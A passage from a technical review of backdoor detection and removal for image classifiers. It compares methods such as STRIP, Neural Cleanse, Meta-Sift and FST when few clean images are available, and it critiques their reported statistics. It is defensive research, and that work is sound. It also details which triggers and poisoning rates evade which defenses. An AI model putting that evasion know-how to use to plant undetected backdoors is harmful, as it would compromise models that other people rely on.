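Xu and colleagues summarize these results as average accuracies of 60.56% for Neural Cleanse, 78.61% for Unicorn, 86.39% for the repaired BTI-DBF and 97.22% for BAN. But five sixths of the models have a backdoor, so a detector that flagged every model would score 83.3%, more than Unicorn. The separate counts are more useful because they show that Unicorn flagged a third of the clean models, which would make it hard to use on a collection of mostly clean ones.

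Neural Cleanse did well on BadNets and Blended, without false alarms. On Blended, it was slightly better than all three newer methods. Xu and colleagues suggest that these simpler attacks leave weaker traces in the last-layer features the newer detectors rely on. Neural Cleanse failed completely on IAD because a single mask and pattern cannot represent a trigger that differs from image to image. So for these attacks, its success depended more on whether the trigger was the same on every image than on how much of the image it covered.

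BAN has the best record in this comparison. It also detected all 20 models backdoored with SSDT, an attack whose trigger varies with the input and works only on images from certain classes, while Neural Cleanse and Unicorn detected none of them. These results are strong, but BAN's own developers ran the comparison, always with 500 clean images and without varying the strength of each trigger. They did not test BAN with 50 images, where its search for harmful weight changes might fit the few available images instead of exposing the backdoor.

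### One clean image per class, or none

*Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) presents a detector for a defender who has only one clean image per class (ten images for CIFAR-10 and 43 for GTSRB). For each class k, the detector runs two searches similar to Neural Cleanse's. The first looks for a single change that alters the model's predictions for all images outside class k but not for those in it. The second looks for a separate change for each image that makes the model classify it as k.

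In a clean model, the universal change and the individual ones usually work in different ways. If class k is the target of a backdoor, both should exploit it and have similar effects inside the network. The detector computes the cosine similarity between the features that the two changes produce just before the final classification, and marks the class as suspicious if the similarity is high across images.

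This verdict does not depend on the size of the reconstructed trigger, but both searches still have an L1 penalty on the mask, so they favor small changes. For triggers that may cover much of the image, Wang, Zhang and colleagues suggest repeating the searches with several penalty weights and examining each result. Having few images is also a problem, because a universal change that only has to work on nine images may resemble the individual changes even without a backdoor, which would raise the similarity for clean classes. With only one image outside class k, the two searches would be almost the same.

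The second detector needs no real images, because the backdoor is expected to respond to the trigger regardless of the rest of the image. It starts from random noise and looks for the changes that most strongly activate the network's internal neurons. In a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 with a poisoning rate of 10%, these changes revealed the shape of the trigger.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.99 for both detectors, over three architectures and the CIFAR-10, GTSRB and ImageNet datasets. That is impressive for ten images or none, but as with MNTD, the owner of one model can't tell from a high AUC where to set the threshold. Most of the triggers were small dots, crosses and triangles, along with watermarks on ImageNet. The tests did not include the attacks with warped images and input-specific triggers that later defeated Neural Cleanse.

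*MM-BD* (2022) detects backdoors without clean images or assumptions about the type of trigger, though removing a backdoor does require clean images. It uses the margin of a class, which is the gap between the model's score for that class and its highest score for any other. For each class, an optimizer searches for the input with the largest margin. This input need not look like a real image or contain anything like the trigger. Backdoor training teaches the model to choose the target class even when the rest of the image points to another, which tends to give the target class an unusually large maximum margin. The method also covers backdoors that work only on images from some classes.

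These detectors are more plausible choices than Neural Cleanse or BAN for a defender with fewer than a hundred clean images, because they were built for that situation. They still compare classes, so they help little with a two-class model. *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* (2025) extends trigger reconstruction to diffusion models, which have no classes and generate images by removing noise in many steps. A backdoored diffusion model also removes a little of the trigger at each step, and the method estimates the trigger from these traces.

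## Separating poisoned from clean samples when trusted data is scarce

Neural Cleanse and its successors test a whole model, while a sample detector computes a score for each image and flags the image if the score crosses a threshold. Some detectors need clean images to compute the score. Most need them to choose the threshold, which usually takes many more clean images than computing the score.

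### STRIP: mixing images together

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, proposed a detector that screens the inputs of a running model. It mixes the incoming image with N random clean images, one at a time, and passes the N mixtures to the model. If the incoming image is clean, the predictions depend on what was mixed in. If it carries a trigger that still works in the mixtures, the model keeps choosing the target class. STRIP computes the average entropy of the predictions,

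H = −(1/N) Σₙ Σᵢ yₙᵢ log₂ yₙᵢ

where yₙᵢ is the probability that the model gives to class i for mixture n. It flags the image if H is too low. Strictly, H measures how unsure the model is about each mixture. A model that confidently chose a different class every time would also have an H near zero, so the method relies on clean mixtures confusing the model.

Gao and colleagues tested 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images per setting, with N = 100. On CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, a threshold meant to flag 1% of clean images caught every triggered image. On handwritten digits with a nine-pixel square, it missed 1.85% of triggered images, although they state that the miss rate at this threshold is always below 1%.

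Mixing also weakens the trigger. If each mixture averages two images, a pattern blended at a ratio of 0.2 drops to 0.1. Chen and colleagues' face-recognition experiments showed that halving the ratio can reduce the attack success rate (ASR) of a faint pattern to almost nothing. STRIP should therefore catch stronger triggers more easily, and Gao and colleagues found that detection improved as they made a small trigger more opaque. The effect was slight, since even at 90% transparency STRIP missed the trigger only 0.10% of the time, at a false-alarm rate of 0.5%.

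They also spread a Hello Kitty cartoon over the whole image at 70% transparency. The highest entropy of any triggered image was 0.0024 and the lowest of any clean image was 0.0035, so a threshold between them made no errors. The gap was much narrower than for a small opaque trigger on the same dataset, where the two values were below 0.00000001 and 0.029.

Veldanda and Garg got much worse results with a threshold that flagged 3% of clean inputs:

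| Trigger | Dataset | Triggered inputs that STRIP missed |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern that shifts each digit to the next | Digits | 99.22% |
| Fixed noise, training labels unchanged | Digits | 43.45% |
| Yellow triangle and red square together | CIFAR-10 | 22.22% |
| Post-it note | Traffic signs | 100% |
| Photo filter over the whole image | Traffic signs | 99.95% |
| Sunglasses | Faces | 10.34% |
| Lipstick | Faces | 18.42% |
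| Lipstick, eyebrows or sunglasses, same target | Faces | 11.79%, 63.73%, 5.84% |
| Lipstick, eyebrows or sunglasses, different targets | Faces | 15.90%, 53.64%, 15.58% |

The attack that shifts each digit has no single target class, so the predictions vary between mixtures much as they would for a clean digit. The defense also fails on the photo filter, which changes every pixel just as the Hello Kitty trigger does. The Hello Kitty cartoon remains visible when mixed with another image, but mixing in an unfiltered photograph probably spoils the filter's effect. Whether a trigger survives mixing seems to matter more than how much of the image it covers.

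The Post-it note result is harder to explain, because the note is an ordinary patch with one target class and Gao and colleagues had caught every triggered sign in their own test. The note's position may be the reason. When STRIP blends two images, a note on one sign overlaps the sign in the other image. *MISA* (2021) shows traffic-sign models in which triggers in the main part of the image produced higher entropy than clean images, whereas STRIP relies on triggered images having lower entropy.

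The face models with three triggers provide the closest test of trigger size here, because the model stays the same while the trigger changes. STRIP missed the eyebrow trigger far more often than the larger sunglasses trigger. But the triggers also differ in color and position, and in one model STRIP caught the lipstick trigger about as often as the sunglasses.

STRIP is also weak against backdoors that work only on images from certain classes. Gao and colleagues trained one that succeeded on 98.20% of triggered images from seven source classes, but on less than 20% from two others. STRIP's entropy scores for clean and triggered images still had different distributions, but Gao and colleagues concluded that the method appears ineffective here unless the defender has triggered examples to help set the threshold.

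### SCALE-UP: amplifying the pixels

*SCALE-UP* (2023) multiplies all of an image's pixel values by several factors and counts how often the model repeats its original prediction. The prediction tends to stay the same for triggered images and change for clean ones. The method is for a defender who can submit images to someone else's model and see only the predicted label. It has one version that needs no clean images and another that uses a few from each class to estimate how stable predictions are for ordinary images of that class.

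Tripling pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1 leaves a black patch black, and a white patch stays white because values cannot exceed 1. Tripling may strengthen a faint blended trigger in a dark image but erase it in a bright one. For example, blending white into a dark pixel at a ratio of 0.1 raises its value from 0.1 to 0.19, and tripling enlarges the difference from 0.09 to 0.27. The same blend raises a mid-gray pixel from 0.5 to 0.55, but tripling brings both values to 1, which erases the difference.

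*CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested MSPC, a later method that finds poisoned training images using the same kind of signal as SCALE-UP. After the defense, ASR was 0.3% for BadNets and 0.7% for Blended, but 54.2% for the image-warping attack WaNet. For two attacks that leave the training labels unchanged, it was 77.3% and 89.4%. These figures depend on both the filter and how well the defense repaired the model, so they are only indirect evidence about SCALE-UP's signal.

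### Spectral Signatures: looking for outliers in feature space

Spectral Signatures, which Tran, Li and Madry introduced in 2018, needs the suspect training set but no clean images. The defender trains a model on all the data and collects the model's features for each example. Within each class, the method finds the direction in which these features vary most (the top eigenvector of their covariance matrix). It scores each example by how far it lies along that direction and treats the examples with the highest scores as poisoned.

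This works if the poisoned examples themselves cause the largest variation. Suppose a share ε of a class is poisoned and the average features of its poisoned and clean examples are a distance d apart. The separation adds

ε(1 − ε)d²

to the variance along the line between the two groups. If a class has 5,000 clean and 500 poisoned images, ε(1 − ε) is about 0.083. The added variance then exceeds the clean images' largest natural variance only if d is more than about 3.5 times the corresponding standard deviation. A stronger trigger helps the defender if it moves the features further, which its size in pixels does not guarantee, and with fewer poisoned images d must be larger still.

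Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, used the Spectral Signatures outlier score to pick presumably clean samples, keeping the 100 lowest scorers in each class. In a BadNets experiment where a third of the target class was poisoned, 76% of the images they kept from that class were clean, compared with 66.7% for a random choice. Against two other attacks, the score did slightly worse than random. These results show that a low outlier score is weak evidence that a sample is clean, but they don't measure how well Spectral Signatures removes outliers, which is what it was built to do.

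### Setting a threshold with few clean images

Suppose a defender tries a detector on n clean images and gets no false alarm. If the true false-alarm rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the highest rate compatible with it is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Clean images, no false alarm | True false-alarm rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
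| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 2,500 | 0.12% |

With 50 clean images, a defender cannot confirm that the false alarm rate is at most 1%. That takes about 300 clean images with no false alarms, or about 475 with one. With no false alarms in 50 images, the upper bound on the rate is 5.8%. A system that classifies 10,000 clean images a day would raise 580 false alarms at that rate, compared with 100 at 1%. Setting the threshold at the most extreme of the 50 clean scores does not help, because the same bound applies.

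Gao and colleagues fit a normal distribution to the clean entropies and set the threshold at its 1st percentile, instead of counting false alarms. This makes better use of a small sample if the distribution is normal, but estimating the mean and standard deviation from 50 images still leaves the threshold uncertain.

A threshold aimed at 1% would usually give a true rate between about 0.2% and 3.7%, even if the entropies were exactly normal.

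How much this matters depends on the gap between clean and triggered scores. For one CIFAR-10 trigger, the clean entropies had a mean of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.30, so the threshold might be anywhere from 0.11 to 0.43. Any threshold in this range would catch the triggered inputs, because their entropies were all close to zero. For digits, the clean entropies had a mean of 0.196 and a standard deviation of 0.074, so the fitted threshold would be negative about one time in eight. STRIP would then flag nothing, because entropy is never negative. Gao and colleagues had the same problem on digits when they aimed for a false-alarm rate of 0.05%.

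STRIP needs far fewer clean images to compute its score than to check its threshold. On traffic signs, mixing each input with ten images was enough to separate clean from triggered inputs completely. Fifty clean images are plenty for computing the score but too few for checking the threshold.

The same arithmetic applies to missed triggers. *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024) reports that STRIP flagged none of 20 triggered images, all from one class. The true detection rate for that class could still be as high as 14%. This is enough to show that STRIP misses most images with this trigger from that class, but it is weak evidence about other classes.

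### A few poisoned images in the trusted set

A defender without trusted images might try to pick some out of the suspect dataset. Zeng and colleagues measured what happens when this goes slightly wrong, by adding poisoned or mislabeled examples to the trusted sets of five defenses:

| Defense | Bad examples in the trusted set | Score with a clean set | Score with the contaminated set |
|---|---|---|---|
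| Frequency Detector (finds poisoned images) | 1 of 100 | 99.95% of poison caught | 3.11% |
| MNTD (detects backdoored models) | 10 of 1,000 | AUC 99.92% | 62.78% |
| Neural Cleanse (removal) | 30 of 1,000 | ASR 18.83% | 62.67% |
| I-BAU (removal) | 8 of 1,000 | ASR 12.58% | 81.82% |
| MW-Net (training with wrong labels) | 20 of 100 | Accuracy 91.18% | 81.84% |

Neural Cleanse and I-BAU both retrain the model on trusted images, some of which have a simulated trigger added but keep their correct label. A poisoned image among them has the real trigger and the attacker's label, so it reinforces the backdoor. Zeng and colleagues suggest that I-BAU is more sensitive because it adds the simulated trigger to fewer images. They show only one level of contamination for each defense, so their results don't show where the damage begins. But eight poisoned images in a thousand is far fewer than the 50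 or so expected in a random draw from a dataset with 5% poisoning.

Checking the images by eye may not be enough either. Zeng and colleagues hired 48 people from three data-labeling companies to inspect CIFAR-10 datasets of 1,000 images, 10% of them poisoned. When an attack changed both image and label, the inspectors missed 10.8% of the poisoned images. They also rejected 9.13% of clean images across all attacks. At these rates, about 11 poisoned and 818 clean images would pass inspection, so 1.3% of the accepted images would be poisoned, more than it took to defeat I-BAU. When the attack left the labels correct, the inspectors missed over 86% of the poisoned images, barely better than guessing. CIFAR-10 images are tiny, and people might do better with larger ones.

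### Meta-Sift

Zeng and colleagues' method, Meta-Sift, extracts a small clean set from a poisoned dataset. It doesn't have to find every clean image, so it can discard doubtful ones. A model trained only on clean data should make large errors on poisoned data, so Meta-Sift searches for the split in which a model trained on one part has the highest possible loss on the other. The training part must contain most of the data, on the assumption that most of the dataset is clean.

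Trying every division is impossible, so each example i gets a weight vᵢ between 0 and 1, where 1 means "use for training". The task becomes to maximize

Σ (1 − vᵢ) · L(θ*, zᵢ)

where L is the loss on example zᵢ and θ* is the model that minimizes the weighted training loss Σ vᵢ · L(θ, zᵢ). A small network of about 100 nodes computes each weight from the example's loss, which saves optimizing tens of thousands of weights separately. The procedure is as follows:

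1. Train a classifier on the whole dataset for one pass, with every weight set to 1.
2. Take a batch of examples and make a trial update of the classifier, using the current weights.
3. Adjust the weighting network according to the trial classifier's loss on examples with low weights. To save time, compute this adjustment through only a few of the last layers.
4. Update the classifier itself with the new weights, and continue with further batches. Stop early, while most examples still have high weights.
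5. Repeat the training with different random seeds to get several pairs of classifier and weighting network.
6. Perturb each example at random, combine the weights it receives from all the pairs, and keep the same number of top-weighted examples from each class.

A reimplementation needs care with the sign of the update in step 3. The objective requires raising the loss on low-weight examples, but the update that Zeng and colleagues print subtracts the gradient, which would lower it.

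The Meta-Sift paper reports that its method selected sets with no poisoned images under a wide range of attacks, and that defenses using these sets did about as well as with randomly chosen clean images, or better. The effect of trigger strength should depend on whether the attacker changes the labels. A relabeled image produces a large loss even if its trigger is too faint to notice, because the label is wrong. If the label is correct, only the change to the image distinguishes it from a clean one, so a weak trigger should be harder to detect.

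### CLIP-guided separation

Xu, Yang and colleagues use CLIP as a trusted model instead of relying on trusted images. CLIP is a public model trained on 400 million image-text pairs, and it can classify an image by comparing it with the class names. It needs no training on the suspect dataset, so it has not learned the backdoor there.

The method computes two scores for each training example, both of the form −log p(y | x), where y is the label in the dataset. CLIP supplies the probability for one score, and a high value suggests a wrong label. The suspect model supplies it for the other after five passes through the data, and a very low value suggests a trigger that the model learned unusually fast. The method then ranks the examples on each score:

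- An example counts as clean if it is outside the top 20% on the CLIP score and outside the bottom 20% on the suspect model's score.
- It counts as triggered if it is in the top 10% on the CLIP score or the bottom 10% on the suspect model's score.
- The method sets the rest aside.

Finally, it retrains the suspect model on the clean group, trains it not to predict the given labels for the triggered group, and moves its predictions for that group toward CLIP's. Across eleven attacks on CIFAR-10, average ASR fell from 97.2% to 0.2%, while clean accuracy rose from 91.7% to 93.2%. Both scores were necessary. ASR averaged 46.4% for attacks with unchanged labels when the method used only CLIP's score, and 57.7% for attacks whose triggers vary between images when it used only the suspect model's.

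The cutoffs are fixed percentages, so the method always marks between 10% and 20% of the data as triggered, even in a clean dataset. This removes the need for threshold calibration, but it also means the defender cannot use the method to determine whether a dataset is poisoned.

The clean group can also serve as the trusted set for other defenses. Xu, Yang and colleagues tried this with four: Fine-Pruning and ANP, which remove neurons, I-BAU, and mode connectivity repair (MCR), which searches for a clean model along a path between trained models. They counted a defense as successful if it reduced ASR to 20% or less. Each defense faced eleven attacks:

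| Defense | Successes with 5% clean data | With a split of the full poisoned dataset | With a split of 10% of that dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-Pruning | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| ANP | 8 | 10 | 9 |
| I-BAU | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| MCR | 4 | 10 | 3 |
| Total (of 44) | 23 | 35 | 25 |

Xu, Yang and colleagues describe the rise from 23 to 35 as a 50% improvement. But the split keeps about 70% of the data, roughly 35,000 images, compared with 2,500 in the 5% clean set, and they suggest that this larger quantity explains the gain. MCR accounts for half of the gain, and when it used a tenth of the dataset, it did slightly worse than with the clean images. Two of Fine-Pruning's three new successes barely qualified, with ASRs of 19.0% and 19.3%.

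The run with 10% of the dataset is a fairer comparison. The defenses had 2,500 clean images or, if the split again kept 70%, about 3,500 filtered ones. They succeeded 23 times with the clean images and 25 times with the filtered ones. Filtered data therefore seems roughly as useful as a similar amount of clean data, at least at this scale. Neither run tests a defender with 50 images.

After I-BAU was applied against GCB, an attack that alters only training labels, the ASR was 12.8% with clean data but 86.4% and 87.6% with the two splits. A few poisoned images left in the splits could explain the difference, given how sensitive I-BAU is to them, but confirming this would require counting them.

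Weak triggers can get past the split. Xu, Yang and colleagues designed an attack that hid half of the trigger at random and reduced its opacity. Many faintly triggered images escaped detection, but they also had the least effect on what the model learned. The method caught most of the strongly triggered images, and ASR after the full defense was 2.4%.

The larger risk is that CLIP may be inaccurate on the dataset's subject. On photographs of house numbers, CLIP had 13.4% accuracy with ten classes, and one attack kept an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%. Using a version of CLIP with 38.8% accuracy reduced the ASR to 2.6%. On a two-class medical dataset, the ASR was 69.5% with standard CLIP and 6.1% with a version trained on medical images. A defender in a specialized field should check CLIP's accuracy first, which still requires some correctly labeled images.

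### Mellivora Capensis

*Mellivora Capensis* (Pu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses neither clean images nor an outside model. Its method, MeCa, relies on the observation that adversarial noise in a random patch of the image changes a backdoored model's predictions less for poisoned images than for clean ones. The two groups overlap in how much their predictions change, so MeCa begins with the images whose predictions change most, which are probably clean. It trains the model to get these wrong while continuing to train on the rest, then repeats the selection with a larger share of the data. The resulting model keeps the backdoor but loses most of its ability to classify clean images correctly. MeCa treats the images that this model misclassifies as clean and trains a new model on them.

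Over five standard attacks on CIFAR-10, average ASR fell from 88.36% to 0.53%, and accuracy fell from 87.12% to 85.14%. On Imagenette, which has 9,469 larger training images, accuracy fell from 94.14% to 70.20%. That is a large loss, especially for a defender who does not know whether the data is poisoned.

Some of the attacks on CIFAR-10 were weak even before the defense. WaNet had an ASR of only 51.3%, and one of three further attacks designed to resist detection had 37.3%. After the defense, ASR was 0.00% in nearly every case, which is odd for a model with 85% accuracy. If its errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, 1.7% of images from other classes would be misclassified as the target class even without a working backdoor. MeCa may be discarding many genuine images of the target class, because a model that retains only the backdoor may still label them correctly. Accuracy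 for each class would show whether this happens.

Pu and colleagues tested poisoning rates from 5% to 20%, while their theoretical argument covers the limit where there are as many poisoned images as clean ones. Their standard triggers included a 3×3 patch and a cartoon blended at a ratio of 0.2, but they did not vary the strength of either.

Spectral Signatures, Meta-Sift, CLIP-guided separation and MeCa all need the training set, which defenders who download a finished model usually lack. They can still screen inputs with STRIP or SCALE-UP, but the backdoor stays in the model. To remove it, they must change the weights using the clean images they have, or use one of the few pruning methods that need no data.

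## Removing a backdoor by fine-tuning on few clean images

The simplest way to repair a downloaded model is to fine-tune it, which means continuing ordinary training on trusted images with correct labels. Plain fine-tuning takes little compute and does not require guessing the trigger, but it often leaves the backdoor working. Later methods change the weights more, which lowers accuracy, and they need clean images to restore it.

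### Why the backdoor survives

Training changes each weight in proportion to the gradient of the loss. The last layer of a classifier computes a score, or logit, for each class from the network's features φₖ(x). With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient for the weight from feature k to class j is

∂L/∂wⱼₖ = (pⱼ − yⱼ) · φₖ(x)

where pⱼ is the probability that the model gives to class j, and yⱼ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others.

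Both factors can be close to zero. If the model already gives the true class a probability of 99.9%, the error pⱼ − yⱼ for that class is −0.001, compared with −0.9 for a ten-class model that is guessing. This is the effect Zhu and colleagues suspect. If feature k responds only to the trigger, φₖ(x) is zero on every clean image, so the gradient for its weights is zero however large the error is. Clean images the model has never seen produce larger errors, but they don't activate such a feature either.

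Min, Qin and colleagues measured the result on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (2023). The table shows their models trained with 1% of the images poisoned. SSBA uses a faint trigger that differs from image to image, and the label-consistent attack (LC) leaves the training labels unchanged.

| Attack | ASR before | ASR after plain fine-tuning | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
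|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 99.83% | 94.52% | 92.12% |
| Blended | 98.12% | 82.36% | 95.13% | 92.97% |
| SSBA | 79.54% | 30.16% | 94.83% | 92.59% |
| LC | 99.16% | 94.83% | 94.33% | 92.65% |

Accuracy fell by about two points in each case, so fine-tuning did change the weights, but it had little effect on the backdoor. Small gradients are therefore only part of the explanation.

Plain fine-tuning worked much better when the attacker had poisoned 10% or more of the data. To find out why, Min, Qin and colleagues examined the model's features. Triggered images formed a separate cluster at high poisoning rates but lay among the genuine images of the target class at 1%. At that low rate, the trigger seems to activate features that the model also uses to recognize the target class, which would explain why fine-tuning preserves them.

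To test this explanation, they replaced the last layer with random weights, froze it and trained only the rest of the network, so the features had to change to fit the new layer. Over four attacks at poisoning rates of 1% and 0.5%, ASR averaged 15.11%, compared with 74.36% for plain fine-tuning. When they trained the random layer too, ASR averaged 52.60%. These results support the idea that the features must change. The frozen random layer also reduced average accuracy from 94.68% to 91.81%.

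### Why few images cost accuracy

Small gradients also limit overfitting. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so many settings would classify 50 images perfectly, but most of them would do badly on other images. Plain fine-tuning usually stays near the original weights, which the model learned from the full training set. If a method moves the weights further away, the model has to relearn from the few images available, and it can fit those perfectly while its accuracy on new images falls.

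The damage depends on how much the model must relearn. A ResNet-18 has 512 features before its last layer, so replacing that layer means relearning 5,130 weights and biases on CIFAR-10 and 102,600 on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. A 1% budget provides only five images per class on Tiny ImageNet.

### Neural attention distillation and sharpness-aware fine-tuning

Neural attention distillation (NAD) fine-tunes a copy of the backdoored model on clean images and uses it as a teacher. It then trains the original model, the student, to minimize

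cross-entropy + β · (distance between the teacher's and student's activations)

where β sets how closely the student must imitate the teacher. This removes the backdoor only if the teacher has lost it. But the teacher is itself a product of plain fine-tuning, and Lukas and Kerschbaum point out that it can pass a surviving backdoor on to the student.

In their tests on CIFAR-10, a BadNets attack still had an ASR of 98% after NAD, whether NAD used 500 or 2,500 clean images. For a blended attack designed to resist detection, ASR was 100% with 500 images, 24% with 1,250 and 12% with 2,500. By contrast, in *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense*, Yang, Xu and colleagues found that NAD reduced the ASR of BadNets from 96.00% to 1.44% with only 100 clean images.

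This difference probably comes more from the attacks than from the clean data. Lukas and Kerschbaum poisoned 0.1% of the training images, while Yang and colleagues poisoned 10% and added the backdoor to a model already trained on clean data. A backdoor that a model learns late may be easier to remove. A claim that NAD "works with 100 images" is therefore incomplete without the poisoning rate and the training procedure.

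FT-SAM, the method of Zhu and colleagues, combines fine-tuning with sharpness-aware minimization. The basic form of that objective is

minimize over θ: the maximum of L(θ + ε) over all ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ

where θ stands for the weights, ε for a small disturbance to them, and ρ for its maximum size. At each step, the optimizer finds a disturbance that raises the loss on the clean images, computes the gradient at the disturbed weights, and applies it to the original ones. The disturbed model makes larger errors, so the gradient is less likely to vanish. The disturbance may also activate the backdoor, as it does in the detector BAN, so some of this gradient probably reaches the weights responsible.

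Min, Qin and colleagues tested a simplified version of FT-SAM with 1,000 clean CIFAR-10 images on 19 combinations of attack and poisoning rate. Average ASR fell from 87.81% to 22.09%, but ASR after the defense ranged from 0.67% to 84.37% across the combinations. With 5,000 Tiny ImageNet images and a transformer instead of a ResNet, average ASR after the defense was 58.47%. The original FT-SAM may lower ASR further than this simplified version did.

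### Pushing the last layer away from its old weights

Feature shift tuning (FST), which Min, Qin and colleagues developed from their random-layer experiments, starts with a random last layer and trains the whole network to minimize

cross-entropy + α⟨w, w₀⟩, subject to ‖w‖ = ‖w₀‖

where w is the new last layer, w₀ the old one, and ⟨w, w₀⟩ their inner product. With the length of w fixed, the inner product equals ‖w₀‖² times the cosine of the angle between them. The penalty therefore makes the new layer point away from the old one, and the features have to change with it. Without the constraint, the optimizer could lower the penalty indefinitely by making w longer.

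With 1,000 clean images, FST reduced average ASR in the same 19 CIFAR-10 tests to 0.52%, while accuracy fell from 94.06% to 93.07%. The ASR of one attack, designed to keep the features of triggered images close to those of clean ones, fell from 83.03% to 1.37%. Min, Qin and colleagues report that FST also performs consistently with 50 clean images, the smallest number they mention.

*Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2024) later tested FST with 1% of the training data, which was 1,000 images for Tiny ImageNet. On that dataset, it reports an average accuracy drop of 26.53 points over nine attacks, but this includes one backdoored model that started at only 2.04% and improved after FST. Over the other eight, accuracy fell from an average of about 56% to about 24%. In FST's original test on the same dataset, accuracy fell only from 85.22% to 79.67%,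 but that test used five times as many images and a pretrained transformer.

Min, Pham and Sun's own method, ULRL (unlearning and relearning), changes less of the last layer:

1. Train the model to increase its loss on the clean images, until its accuracy on them falls below 20%.
2. Measure how far the last-layer weights of each class moved, and flag the classes whose weights changed unusually.
3. Restore the original model and give only the flagged classes random last-layer weights.
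4. Train the whole network to minimize cross-entropy + α · Σ cos(wᵢ, wᵢ⁰), where the sum runs over the flagged classes and wᵢ⁰ stands for the old weights of class i.

They argue that step 1 changes the backdoor's weights most, because amplifying the backdoor is an easy way to increase the errors. In a model with a Blended backdoor, the procedure flagged two of the ten classes, including the target, so it reset 1,026 weights and biases instead of 5,130. ASR fell from 99.92% to 28.09% after three passes through the clean data and to 0.49% after eight.

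FST fixes the length of the weights, so its penalty, like ULRL's, depends only on their direction. Min, Pham and Sun nevertheless criticize FST for penalizing the weights' size and neglecting their direction. The more important difference is that ULRL starts with the last-layer weights of most classes unchanged, so it has less to relearn.

Their hardest CIFAR-10 tests used a VGG19 network and exactly 500 clean images. Fine-pruning, one of the comparison methods, removes some neurons before it fine-tunes the rest:

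| Attack | ASR before | Fine-pruning | FST | ULRL | Accuracy change with ULRL (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 94.43% | 33.86% | 43.30% | 7.79% | −7.11 |
| Blended | 99.50% | 94.45% | 96.12% | 9.51% | −5.43 |
| Blind | 99.29% | 5.54% | 46.08% | 2.00% | +1.36 |
| BppAttack | 99.79% | 4.19% | 3.34% | 2.53% | −0.08 |
| LC | 74.58% | 48.70% | 37.93% | 12.82% | +1.66 |
| SIG (wave pattern) | 98.87% | 7.10% | 2.54% | 6.18% | +0.31 |
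| SSBA | 95.11% | 86.82% | 84.28% | 36.93% | −4.35 |
| IAD | 97.02% | 14.47% | 82.74% | 12.47% | −0.79 |
| Trojan | 100% | 7.72% | 12.20% | 10.60% | −6.59 |
| WaNet | 96.49% | 1.17% | 53.27% | 25.72% | +2.13 |
| Average | 95.51% | 30.40% | 46.18% | 12.66% | −1.89 |

ULRL is clearly better than the other two against Blended, but SSBA still succeeds on more than a third of triggered images after ULRL. The average accuracy loss of 1.89 points is misleading, because ULRL lowered accuracy by 4.35 to 7.11 points on the four models that started above 90% and raised it on several models whose accuracy the attack had reduced. Two pruning methods in the same tests had slightly lower average ASRs than ULRL but reduced accuracy more.

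The network architecture makes a large difference. On a PreAct-ResNet18, with the same triggers and number of clean images, Blended had an ASR of 9.95% after fine-pruning, 11.50% after FST and 0.54% after ULRL. SSBA's ASR was 0.66% after ULRL. The comparison on VGG19 may also be unfair to FST, because that network ends in several linear layers and Min, Pham and Sun had to extend FST's penalty to all of them. For their own method, ULRL, they raised the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.1 when they moved to VGG19. They say an even higher rate eliminates the remaining attacks, but a defender who can't measure ASR wouldn't know it was necessary.

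Min, Pham and Sun also varied the number of clean images from 50 to 5,000 on both networks. With 50 or 100 images, accuracy fell moderately and results varied between attacks. The attack success rate stayed too high for SSBA, WaNet, IAD and an attack with a low-frequency trigger. Min, Pham and Sun suspect that unlearning on so few images doesn't identify the right classes. Results improved considerably at 250 images and were best between 500 and 1,000.

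### The repair method of Pick your Poison

Lukas and Kerschbaum's detector compares a suspect model with a repaired copy, and their method for making that copy is also a defense in its own right. It keeps the weights close to the original while changing the features as much as possible. The loss is

cross-entropy + λ_S · S + λ_P · ‖θ − θ₀‖₂

where θ₀ stands for the original weights. To compute S, the method averages the features of the clean images in each class. Call this average Cᵢ for class i in the original model and Ĉᵢ in the repaired one. For every pair of classes, S adds

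cos(Cᵢ − Cⱼ, Ĉᵢ − Ĉⱼ) + cos(Ĉᵢ, Ĉⱼ)

Reducing the first cosine turns the direction from one class to another away from where it was in the original model. Reducing the second cosine moves the classes apart. Lukas and Kerschbaum expect the features of clean images to move while those of triggered images, which are absent from the training data, stay where they were.

The paper counts a model as repaired if its ASR is at most 5%. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning on 500 clean images reduced the ASR of all six attacks to between 0% and 4%. On ImageNet, 1% of the training data left BadNets at 20%, a blended attack at 44% and a patch attack at 48%, but 2.5% brought all six attacks to 5% or less. Each figure comes from a single run. The paper tests no budget below 1%, which on CIFAR-10 still gives 50 images per class. With one image per class, each average would come from a single image, and S would be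 much less reliable.

Clean accuracy fell by at most two percentage points in all these cases because Lukas and Kerschbaum set that limit and stopped each defense when it lost more. They score each defense by the lowest ASR it reaches within the limit, but a real defender would not know when the model had reached that ASR. The defender would also need at least several hundred clean images to measure a two-point drop, in addition to the paper's budget of 500.

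They chose the settings more realistically. For each dataset, network and budget, they planted their own BadNets backdoor in a model, measured ASR with that known trigger, and used the best settings against every other attack. A defender can do the same without knowing the real trigger.

Under these conditions, plain fine-tuning with weight decay was the best alternative on CIFAR-10. Weight decay shrinks every weight a little at each step, even if its gradient is zero, so it can weaken a backdoor that the clean images never activate. Fine-tuning this way left ASRs of 6% to 64% with 500 images and 4% to 13% with 1,250. It is a baseline worth including in tests of more elaborate methods.

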